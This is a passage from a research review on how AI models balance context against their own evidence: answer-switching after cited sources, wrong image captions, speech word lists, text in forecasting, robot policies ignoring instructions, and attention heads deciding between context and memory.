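Deferring to an expert can still improve accuracy. When the expert's choice was correct, the models answered 84.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.9% with the filler sentence and 30.0% when the expert was wrong. At these rates, mentioning the expert's choice raises accuracy if the expert is right more than about 36% of the time. Training a model to give the same answer with and without such a cue would remove both the harm from wrong choices and the benefit from correct ones. However, real experts' mistakes are probably more plausible than randomly chosen options, so they may mislead models more often.

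In three further versions, the prompt stated how often the source was correct.

| Model | Switch rate, source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The break-even rule from the bridge example also applies here if the source's mistakes and the model's remaining doubt are spread evenly over the other options. The model should then almost never switch to the answer of a source that is right 20% of the time, but if the source is right 90% of the time, the model should switch whenever it is less than 90% sure of its own answer. Gemma and Claude roughly follow this pattern. Qwen switches about equally often whatever the stated accuracy, which is much harder to justify.

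GPT-5.4 looks the most robust when the source is described as 90% accurate, but it may rely on the source too little. Its low switch rate would be right if its confidence in nearly all its correct answers was above 90%. That seems unlikely, because it answered only 46.0% of the questions correctly under the neutral prompt. However, the prompt gives no evidence for the stated accuracy, so some doubt about it is reasonable.

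Switch rates also varied by language. Claude's rate over the four named sources was 3.8% in English and 5.1% in Hindi, but 20.1% to 24.0% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. GPT-5.4's was lower in Hindi and Telugu than in English. The Indian-language questions were not translations of the English ones, and they were harder, with the models answering 48% correctly under the neutral prompt, compared with 62% in English. Correct answers to harder questions are more likely to be lucky guesses, which a hint can easily change. But the gap remained on questions that all three of the other models had answered correctly (6.6% in English and 16.1% in the Indian languages), so difficulty probably explains only part of it.

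## When do image, speech and forecasting models trust text too much?

The context in these models is text that accompanies other data, such as a caption with a photograph, a list of names with a recording, or news reports with a sales history. Many of these models contain a language model. An encoder turns the image or sound into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the text. If the text is wrong, it contradicts other parts of the input, not just what the model learned in training.

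### Wrong descriptions of images

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten vision-language models on 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and the brands shown on web pages. For all but the web-page questions, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions per question, one leading to the correct answer and one to a wrong answer. For a pizza topped with green pepper, the wrong description mentioned broccoli. A third text was a random passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

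The table shows accuracy on the photographs for six of the models, all now old.

| Model | No text | Correct text | Wrong text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 77.9% | 68.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 89.3% | 70.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 87.5% | 51.6% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% | 83.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 93.1% | 42.9% | 79.6% |
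| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 79.4% |

Whether descriptions help overall depends on how often they are correct. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gains 12.9 points from a correct description and loses 50.8 from a wrong one, so descriptions help it overall only if at least 80% are correct. For GPT-4o, 41% is enough. Claude Sonnet does better with every kind of text, even irrelevant text, than with none, so some of its gain can't have come from the text's content.

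Deng and colleagues also looked only at questions on which a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. They then counted which of the two it gave when it had both:

text preference ratio = answers that match the text / answers that match the text or the image

When photographs came with wrong descriptions, the ratio was 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 9.6% for Claude Sonnet. Like the memorisation ratio, it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was 29.2%, although wrong descriptions lowered its accuracy by 34.7 points.

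Wrong text did even more damage on scanned documents, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 53.6% to 10.0%. In the brand task, which matters for detecting fraudulent websites, the researchers inserted an invented brand, "MobrisPremier", into the page's text. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy, while Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.4% to 41.4%. This was a milder test, because the rest of the page's text could still name the real brand, and the prompt told the models to rely mainly on the screenshot. Irrelevant text could also do harm in this task. LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 78.6% to 16.3% when Wikipedia sentences replaced the page's text.

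Several factors changed how strongly the models preferred text:

- **Size:** with wrong descriptions, the ratio fell from 85.5% in the 7-billion-weight LLaVA-NeXT to 67.6% in the 34-billion one.
- **Order:** putting the text before the image raised the ratio in Phi3.5.
- **Relevance:** passages that resembled the question swayed models more than random ones, even though they had nothing to do with the image.
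- **Instructions:** telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image, instead of the text, lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%.
- **Confidence:** models tended to follow the text when they were sure of the answer it gave and unsure of the image, and the reverse.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because these models see far more text than images in training. Suppose there are N text-only examples and M examples with images. Their upper bound on the expected error for images includes the term

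N / (N + M) × ε

where ε measures how much a model's error can differ between the two kinds of data. For text, the corresponding term is M / (N + M) × ε, which is much smaller when N is much larger than M. But these are limits on each kind of error, and they don't determine which input a model will follow when the two disagree.

### What fine-tuning fixes and what it costs

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples in five equal groups: text only, images without added text, images with correct text, images with wrong text, and images with irrelevant text. The results on photographs were as follows.

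| Model | No text | Correct text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 84.2% | 87.0% | 82.7% |

A small amount of training removed most of the harm from wrong text, but it also reduced the benefit of correct text. Correct descriptions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 7.3 points before training and by 2.8 points after. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from relying less on all descriptions, not from distinguishing correct ones from wrong ones. This makes sense given the training data, in which half of the relevant descriptions were wrong.

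On photographs, the training improves LLaVA-NeXT-7B's overall accuracy unless more than about 90% of the descriptions are correct. On scanned documents, which the training data did not include, accuracy with wrong text rose from 10.0% to 42.8%, but accuracy with correct text fell from 90.8% to 75.5%. The original model is therefore more accurate on these documents when more than 68% of the texts are correct. The training helped least with mathematical figures, where accuracy with wrong text rose only from 19.7% to 23.5%.

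### Models that favour the image

Deng and colleagues asked only about the image, so they could only detect models relying too much on text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) also asked about the caption. They might pair a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and ask either what the image showed or what the caption said, with both animals among the options.

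Two of the four models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption, and most of their wrong answers matched the image instead. These errors clearly show under-reliance on text, because the question specified which source to use.

Another of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, had no fixed preference. The table shows its accuracy when image and caption disagreed.

| Set of images | Asked about the image | Asked about the caption |
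|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% | 86.6% |
| CUB-Color (colours of birds) | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | 98.4% |

The model may have followed the caption partly because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, which made it less sure of the image. But it also had some information about the images that it was not using. Each layer of the network contains many attention heads, which carry out attention separately. When Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head by ten, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image question rose from 34.5% to 44.5%, while accuracy on the caption question hardly changed.

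### Wrong object counts

A question can also contain a false statement. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models with about 7 billion weights each on photographs of objects. It kept only the photographs in which a model counted the objects correctly when asked directly, then asked that model to describe one to five more objects than there were. One prompt asked for a description of four waterlilies in a photograph that showed three.

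With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true number but accepted the wrong number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they accepted the wrong number in up to 80% to 90% of cases, even when it was far too high, such as fifty-nine for a picture of nine cats.

The models were also less confident in their own counts above four. Lower confidence could justify accepting a number that is one too high, but not one as far off as fifty-nine cats. The link with confidence was loose, with correlations of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.10 in the three models.

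To find where the error arises, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output, which removes any information the head carries about the specific prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the prompt's number to the true one. They then disabled the top three heads in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other two models.

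| Model | Gave the prompt's number, before | After | Gave the true number, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered the first rate by only 2 to 6 points, so the selected heads play a specific part in copying the number. Many are in the first layer, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL. These two models have different image encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share half of their top ten heads. The error therefore seems to come mainly from the language model, which copies the number early on, rather than from a failure to detect the objects.

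Disabling the heads hardly affected ordinary counting or scores on general image tests. It also reduced a different error, in which the models accepted a prompt's wrong colour for an object. LLaVA-OneVision's error rate fell from 99.0% to 4.8%, and Janus-Pro's fell from 85.2% to 44.6%.

### Word lists for speech recognition

Speech recognisers often receive a biasing list of names and technical terms that may occur in a recording. Most words on a list for a whole company or conference will not occur in a given sentence. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) measured how such irrelevant words affect five systems.

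Three of the systems are speech language models, which receive the list in their prompt. The other two, methods A and B, add a dedicated component to a large version of Whisper. Method A selects the single most relevant entry on the list, or none, for each piece of a word it writes. Method B adds every entry to the vocabulary, so the model can write it as one unit. Huber and Waibel trained both methods with lists of 200 entries, most of them irrelevant to any one recording.

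The table shows the word error rate on the listed words alone, for about 48 hours of speech from YouTube.

| System | No list | Relevant words only | With 10 irrelevant words | With 100 | With 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, method A | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.1% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Whisper, method B | 48.1% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 20.8% | 41.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 9.6% | 20.9% | 27.0% |
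| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 11.7% | 21.4% | 27.9% |

VibeVoice-ASR was the best system with a perfect list, but its error rate nearly tripled with ten irrelevant words. Again, most of the loss does not show up in the overall error rate, which rose only from 7.1% to 8.0% for Qwen3-Omni with 250 irrelevant words.

The speech language models seem to have relied on the list too little, failing to find the right word among the others. Even the longest list was better than no list, so they were not simply copying words from it. A test on recordings of company earnings calls also supports this. A list of 250 irrelevant words did not raise any of the three models' error rates on the rare words, but it raised Method B's from 18.7% to 29.0%, mostly because Method B inserted words from the list that nobody had said. The two types of system therefore need different remedies.

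One remedy for long lists is to filter them first. Huber and Waibel asked Qwen3-Omni whether each listed word occurred in each recording. The filter kept 94% to 99% of the relevant words, depending on the test set, and left an average of one to four words per recording. For the YouTube recordings with 250 irrelevant words, filtering lowered the error rate on listed words from 48.3% to 25.7% for Qwen3-ASR, from 27.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3-Omni and from 27.9% to 8.7% for VibeVoice-ASR.

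The filter also discards some correct words. When the list was already perfect, filtering raised VibeVoice-ASR's error rate from 4.2% to 8.2%. Filtering also takes some 1.6 million queries to check about 250 words against each of the 6,363 YouTube recordings. Method B did better on these recordings without a filter, but it can only use a list, while a speech language model can also use a description of the subject, for example to choose "Far East" over the similar-sounding "forest".

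### Event reports and forecasts

A forecasting model predicts the next values of a series, such as daily petrol prices, from its past values. Developers can add text by giving a language model the numbers and the text in one prompt, or by building a network that combines encodings of the two. They can also have a language model revise a purely numerical model's forecast, or they can average the two models' forecasts.

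Text should help a forecasting model only if it adds information that the past values don't contain. *When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) tested this with artificial series whose trend changed direction. Text describing the change improved forecasts substantially only when the change came at the start of the forecast period, where the past values could not reveal it.

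*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced TimesX, a benchmark with 190 real time series. For each series, language models search the web for relevant events, check the facts and dates, and write descriptions. To test whether the quality of the text matters, the researchers replaced the event descriptions in nine datasets from an older benchmark, Time-MMD, with ones generated by their own method. They kept the numbers, the prompt and the model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) the same.

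The average scaled error fell 7.3%, from 0.906 to 0.840. A scaled error of 1 means a method does no better than repeating the last seasonal cycle. The model was therefore using the text, but the comparison doesn't show which improvement to the text helped, because the new descriptions could differ in accuracy, detail and timing at once.

On TimesX, Gemini's error was 0.787 with only a description of each series. Adding calendar information lowered it to 0.670. Adding events as well did not help (0.674), but adding both events and summaries of related series lowered the error to 0.650. Most of the improvement therefore came from the calendar information.

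Letting a language model revise a numerical forecast did not work well.

| Method | Scaled error |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5, numbers only | 0.645 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, numbers and text | 0.650 |
| Gemini revises TimesFM's forecast as text | 0.653 |
| Gemini writes code to revise TimesFM's forecast | 0.713 |
| Average of TimesFM's and Gemini's forecasts | 0.619 |

One reason may be that Gemini changed forecasts it should have left alone. On a smaller set of series windows, the error of its text-based revisions fell from 0.782 to 0.737 when the prompt included a past example, and to 0.707 when the prompt also explicitly allowed Gemini to make no change. That was slightly lower than the error from averaging, 0.712.

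Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *World2TS*, compared forecasts with and without event descriptions for one series in each of six fields. They tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a forecasting agent, using three measures of error. Context reduced the error in 49 of the 54 comparisons. These are not 54 independent results, because all three measures were calculated from the same forecasts. On mean absolute error alone, context reduced the error in 16 of 18 cases. However, the prompts with context also contained a description of the series and different advice on how to forecast, and the study had no condition with irrelevant events, so it is unclear how much the events themselves contributed.

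Two forecasts show how much the effect of context can vary. In the first, a US health agency had switched from daily to weekly reporting, so the series was near zero on most days and jumped on Fridays. The model smoothed away the next jump when it had no context, but predicted it when given a report of the switch, which reduced its error by 96.7%. In the second, reports of power cuts after a storm led the model to predict that electricity demand would stay low, but demand had already begun to follow its usual daily cycle, and the error rose by 93.1%.

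The storm reports were true, but the model forecast as if a past event would continue to matter, despite instructions to treat such events mainly as explanations of changes already visible in the numbers. Filtering out false text would not prevent this error. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) reports that adding text to numerical forecasts lowers errors by up to 12%, but it leaves a check for misleading text to future work. It suggests judging the text by how well it has matched the series in the past.

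### Stronger evidence or a bias towards text?

A model may follow text because the text is clearer evidence, or because the model is biased towards text. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) separated these explanations by adding noise to the text and blurring the image independently. The models' preference shifted from one source to the other as their relative quality changed. The paper concludes that much of the apparent excessive trust in text arises because the text is stronger evidence, though a bias towards one type of input can add to this effect or offset it.

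That fits Deng and colleagues' test, in which the descriptions stated an answer outright while the image needed interpreting. It would also explain why models favour different sources in different tests. In *Grounding on Request* (2026), all three models favoured text on one set of conflicting images and captions, but both Qwen models favoured the image on two others.

The evidence of a real bias towards text is better for models that answer questions about recordings. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested four models that answered 77% to 97% of questions correctly from the audio alone. When a text contradicted the recording, the models followed that text far more often than when a written version replaced the recording. The content was the same, so its format must have affected how much weight the models gave it.

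Models also tend to trust text over tone of voice. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), six models followed the text in 78% of conflicts over emotion, sarcasm or the speaker's identity. *DEAF* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-Audio named a speaker's emotion correctly 93.6% of the time when the prompt stated it, but at most 2.9% of the time when the text conflicted with the voice. However, the model could have scored 93.6% just by reading the prompt, so that figure doesn't show that it could hear the emotion.

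Some forecasting models have the opposite problem and barely use the text they are given. *Semantics or Structure?* (2026) tested three models that combine numbers with text from a fixed encoder, again on Time-MMD. Replacing the text with empty, shuffled or unrelated text changed the average error by less than 0.5%. The gains that earlier work had credited to text came from an extra column of numbers supplied with it. Gemini's forecasts on the same benchmark did improve with better text, so whether a model uses text depends on how it is built as well as on the data. *Fidel-TS* (2025) found that another model that combines numbers and text made better forecasts with matching text than with text from random dates, which was no better than no text.

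Models in all three fields can misjudge how much to rely on text, sometimes trusting it too much and sometimes too little. Training LLaVA-NeXT to trust text less would help it handle false descriptions, but the same training would further hurt a speech model that already misses the right name in a long list.

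## Why do robot policies often ignore their instructions?

A robot policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements. Many policies rely too little on their instructions, so the robot can grasp an object perfectly and still bring the user the wrong thing.

Most of the policies in this research are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They usually combine a pretrained vision-language model with a component that generates the movements. Developers train the combined model to imitate demonstrations, each labelled with an instruction, and expect it to keep the vision-language model's ability to connect the word "butter" with the butter in the picture.

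The usual test is LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A run succeeds if the scene ends up in the required state.

### How a policy can succeed without reading

If each scene appears in training with only one task, the images (part of x) already reveal the instruction c. For the movements y in every training example, this means that

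p(y | x, c) = p(y | x)

If each scene in the demonstrations always comes with the same instruction, a policy that looks only at the scene can fit them as well as one that also reads the instruction. Reading the instruction reduces the training error only if the same scene sometimes comes with a different request, such as one for the butter instead of the soup.

Standard LIBERO scores don't reveal this problem because the test tasks reuse the instructions, objects and goals from training and only slightly shift the objects' starting positions, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. When the researchers moved objects further or changed the task, models that had scored above 90% on the standard test scored as low as zero.

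In one example, the researchers replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements and still grasped the salad dressing. When they kept the original instruction but put a can of soup where the dressing bottle had been, the robot grasped the soup. When they left that spot empty, it closed its gripper on air. These examples all come from one task, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

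*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, compared with about 60 for moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose. An empty instruction hardly affected the success of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on the Object suite. But the original OpenVLA did not ignore its instructions completely, since rewording them lowered its success by 49.7 points. The paper's conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is therefore too strong as a general claim.

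### Asking for something else in the same scene

A policy that still succeeds when its instruction is reworded may be processing the new wording correctly or ignoring the instruction altogether. Substituting a valid instruction for a different task can distinguish the two, because a policy that ignores instructions will not change its behavior in response.

| New instruction in the soup scene | Policy that understands it | Policy that ignores it |
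|---|---|---|
| The soup request, reworded | Takes the soup | Takes the soup |
| "xxx" | Has no correct action | Takes the soup |
| A request for the tomato sauce | Takes the tomato sauce | Takes the soup |

When Fei and colleagues made such replacements in the Object suite, success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually carried out the original task. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did the same with four newer models and also tested two of them on real robots. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The requested object was always visible and within reach.

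| Setting | Model | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots chose the wrong object but handled it well. They completed the original task in 69.5% to 95.0% of runs, so clumsiness can't explain these results.

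### When the instruction adds nothing to the image

The Object suite is a hard case for instruction-following because each target appears with its own set of surrounding objects, so the image can identify the target without the instruction. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compared it with suites in which the image contains less information about the target or presents it differently. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and then 5,400 with π0.5.

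In the swap test, the robot started from the usual position for one task but received the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. The researchers used six versions of each instruction: the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, only its content words, random letters and an empty string. A program checked the end conditions of every task in the suite to identify which task the robot had completed. The Spatial tasks all share one goal, so the researchers could only make their instructions unreadable, not swap them.

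The next table shows how often the policies still succeeded when the instruction was random letters or empty. The OpenVLA-OFT column is for a single policy trained on all four suites.

| Suite | What identifies the task | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only the instruction, since ten tasks share one scene | 10% | 7–12% |
| Spatial | The starting positions, since all tasks share one goal | 82–86% | 76–79% |
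| Object | The set of surrounding objects | 100% | 62–72% |

Without a readable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT fell back on a default task, such as turning on the stove, which is the right task about one time in ten. The 10% on Goal therefore doesn't mean that the policy recovered some of the instruction's meaning.

With readable instructions for a different task, the contrast between the suites was even sharper.

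| Model | Goal: did the requested task | Object: did the requested task | Object: did the scene's usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 30% |

These OpenVLA-OFT figures come from policies trained on one suite each, but the policy trained on all the suites gave almost the same result, following 98% of swapped instructions in Goal and none in Object. The same policy can therefore follow instructions where training made them necessary and ignore them where the image was enough. In Goal, OpenVLA-OFT still followed 67% of instructions after 30% of their words were deleted.

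OpenVLA-OFT learns to ignore instructions that add no information in training, while π0.5 still uses them to some extent. In 42% of the conflicting Object runs, π0.5 completed neither task. It looks less robust than OpenVLA-OFT when the instruction is gibberish, but it is much more likely to fetch what the user requests.

Xie and Alanwar plausibly attribute this difference to the training recipe, but the two models also differ in architecture and in the data they were trained on before LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues' results for π0.5 add to the uncertainty. They also tried five alternative objects in each scene, but their π0.5 completed the requested task in only 11.5% of runs and the original task in 69.5%. If the two studies used differently fine-tuned versions of π0.5, a model's name isn't enough to predict how well it follows instructions.

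### A cue that training failed to teach

Xie and Alanwar also tried to make a policy ignore its instructions. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal demonstrations after adding a coloured square to the corner of every image from one of the cameras, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. Because the colour alone identified the task, they expected the policy to learn to ignore the instruction. But it still followed 92% of swapped instructions when the square indicated the scene's usual task, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

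The researchers' explanation is that OpenVLA could already use instructions, so reading them reduced the training error before the model needed to learn the colours. This makes sense, but the square was small and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, so different training might have taught the model to use the square. As the researchers acknowledge, their evidence that redundancy causes neglect is still a correlation across three suites.

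Some policies follow other visual cues instead of the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. Some models did the task that matched the camera position instead of the one they were given. SmolVLA, a small model, never did this, but it often did after the researchers replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma, the one that π0 uses. The training data alone therefore doesn't determine which cue a policy learns.

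### Instructions still have effects inside the network

Most of these models do not ignore their instructions completely. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal. Replacing only the nouns with random ones lowered success much less, to 96.6% on Object and 81.5% on Goal.

They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the requested object from the network's internal encoding of the instruction. The probes were almost always right, even for models that usually grasped the wrong object. This was an easy test, because the network had just encoded text containing the object's name. The result shows that the network keeps the name, but not that it connects the name with the object in the image. An attention-based measure suggests that little of this information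 reaches the movements. By that measure, the instruction supplied about 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's movements on LIBERO, and 9.7% on the real robot. The researchers don't claim that this small share causes the failures.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used activation patching to test whether instructions causally influence a model's predicted movements in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* They ran a model once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one. They then copied one layer's internal values from the first run into the second and measured how much the error in the predicted movements changed. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movements.

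In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects, as did removing the instruction. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had about as little effect as using a synonym for the real one. Naming absent objects also had fairly little effect in π0.5. The other results for π0.5 are less certain because most of the study used a faster approximation of patching, which correlated closely with the exact method in GR00T (0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09).

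The study measured error against the original demonstration and never ran the robots on the altered instructions. A large effect therefore shows that a word influenced the movement, but it doesn't show that the model used the word correctly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that an instruction can strongly influence a policy and still lead it to the wrong object. They requested a different object in an unchanged scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model went to the scene's usual target. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training. These models had learned to associate the instruction with a location, and they went there regardless of what the image showed. That could also explain many of the runs in which Xie and Alanwar's π0.5 completed neither task, because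 the learned location might hold the wrong object or nothing.

In the robot policy π0.5, the instruction affects the robot's movements by two routes. One goes directly from the words to the movements, and the other goes through the encoding of the image, where the model can locate the named object. When researchers moved the requested object from its usual place, the robot reached it in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs. The model was therefore using the image to find the object, but the location it remembered usually had more influence on where the robot moved.

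### Training on language without images

If the image makes the instruction redundant, removing the image from part of the training should force a policy to rely on the instruction. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *LA4VLA*. They argue that images dominate ordinary training because a demonstration contains hundreds of images but usually only one instruction.

In one experiment, a policy was trained with images on short movements, such as lowering an object, and then tested with the images changed or removed while the instruction and the robot's state stayed the same. With the right images, 98% of its movements went in the instructed direction. This fell to 63% without images and to 35% with images from the opposite movement, which is below the 50% expected from random choice.

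To create training data without images, the researchers used a vision-language model to divide 9,560 existing demonstrations into short segments and describe each movement without mentioning what things looked like. Human checkers kept 33,116 segments. The researchers pretrained a model with about a billion weights to predict the movements from these descriptions and the robot's state, then fine-tuned it with images on the final tasks. For comparison, they pretrained a second copy on the same segments with images, and a third on a mixture of segments with and without images.

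| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% |
| With images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| Mixture | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

The real-robot tasks are the most relevant, because the scene looked the same whichever button, shelf position or grid cell the instruction named. On these tasks, pretraining without images raised success by 33 points compared with pretraining with images. Each figure comes from only 60 runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. On LIBERO, where a policy can often succeed without reading the instruction, the gain was less than a point.

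The researchers also report better robustness to noisy camera images, but this evidence is weaker. On the two real-robot tasks in that test, noise lowered the success rate of the policy pretrained without images from 90% to 67.5%, and that of the policy pretrained with images from 52.5% to 42.5%. The first policy did better with noise mainly because it started higher, since it lost 22.5 points while the second lost 10.

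After pretraining without images, the model moved in the instructed direction 99% of the time. When its robot state came from a movement in the opposite direction, it still did so 95% of the time. But the model received no images in either test. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the test with conflicting images after the final fine-tuning, when the model received images again. The higher success on real robots could therefore come from closer attention to the instruction, better control of the arm, or both.

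## What inside the network decides between context and memory?

In the robot policy π0.5, a direct route from the words to the movements competed with a route through the image, and blocking one changed where the robot went. Researchers have also looked for competing routes in language models by giving them prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and tracing how the network arrives at "Rome" or "Paris".

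A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, keeps a running internal state for each word of the prompt. The state is a long list of numbers, and every layer updates it by addition:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention heads bring in information from earlier words. A feed-forward layer works on one word's state at a time and can add facts the model associates with that word, such as Paris for France. After the last layer, the network converts the final word's state into a score for every possible next word. Some updates from the heads and layers raise the score of "Rome" and others raise the score of "Paris", so the answer depends on their combined effect.

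### Tracing the two answers

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced such prompts through GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1,200 attention heads. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without context. They set the output of one part of the network to zero and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. Feed-forward layers mattered most early in the network, and attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, where it carries information to the final word.

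The researchers also blocked attention from the final word to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking "France" in the same false sentence made "Paris" less likely. The false sentence therefore contributed to both answers, by providing a city to copy and by repeating the name of the country whose capital the model remembered.

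These tests are causal, since the researchers changed one part and observed the effect. Fouilhé and colleagues instead read the internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last, in all 31 of their models. The scores of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits Jin and colleagues' account, but it is only a correlation, so it shows where the preference becomes readable without showing which part produced it.

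### Switching heads off

To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues ran the model once on the original prompt and once with "Rome" replaced by a meaningless marker. They then repeated the original run, replacing one head's output with its output from the altered run and holding all other heads fixed. If this made "Rome" less likely relative to "Paris", the head had been carrying the context's answer, and they called it a context head. They used a similar test to find memory heads, which promote the remembered answer.

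Switching off the context heads should then make a model answer from memory more often, and switching off the memory heads should make it answer from the context more often. The table shows results for three of the eight models tested.

| Model | Remembered answer, all heads on | Remembered answer, context heads off | Context's answer, all heads on | Context's answer, memory heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
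| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 97.4% |

Attention heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected answers about other facts, though less reliably. With the context heads turned off, the share of answers GPT-2 XL gave from memory rose from 42.2% to 74.4% on questions about official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a set of questions about countries.

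The experiment shows that these heads strongly affect which answer the model gives to a short, simple prompt. It doesn't show that the heads store the facts or that they have no other function. Jin and colleagues did not measure how removing the heads affects the model's other abilities.

### One head can have both roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B and measured the change in the probability of the context's answer. They did this with a single sentence as the context, then repeated the test with a coherent passage supporting the false answer. The table shows the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence test.

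| Head (layer, number) | Change with a false sentence | Change with a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
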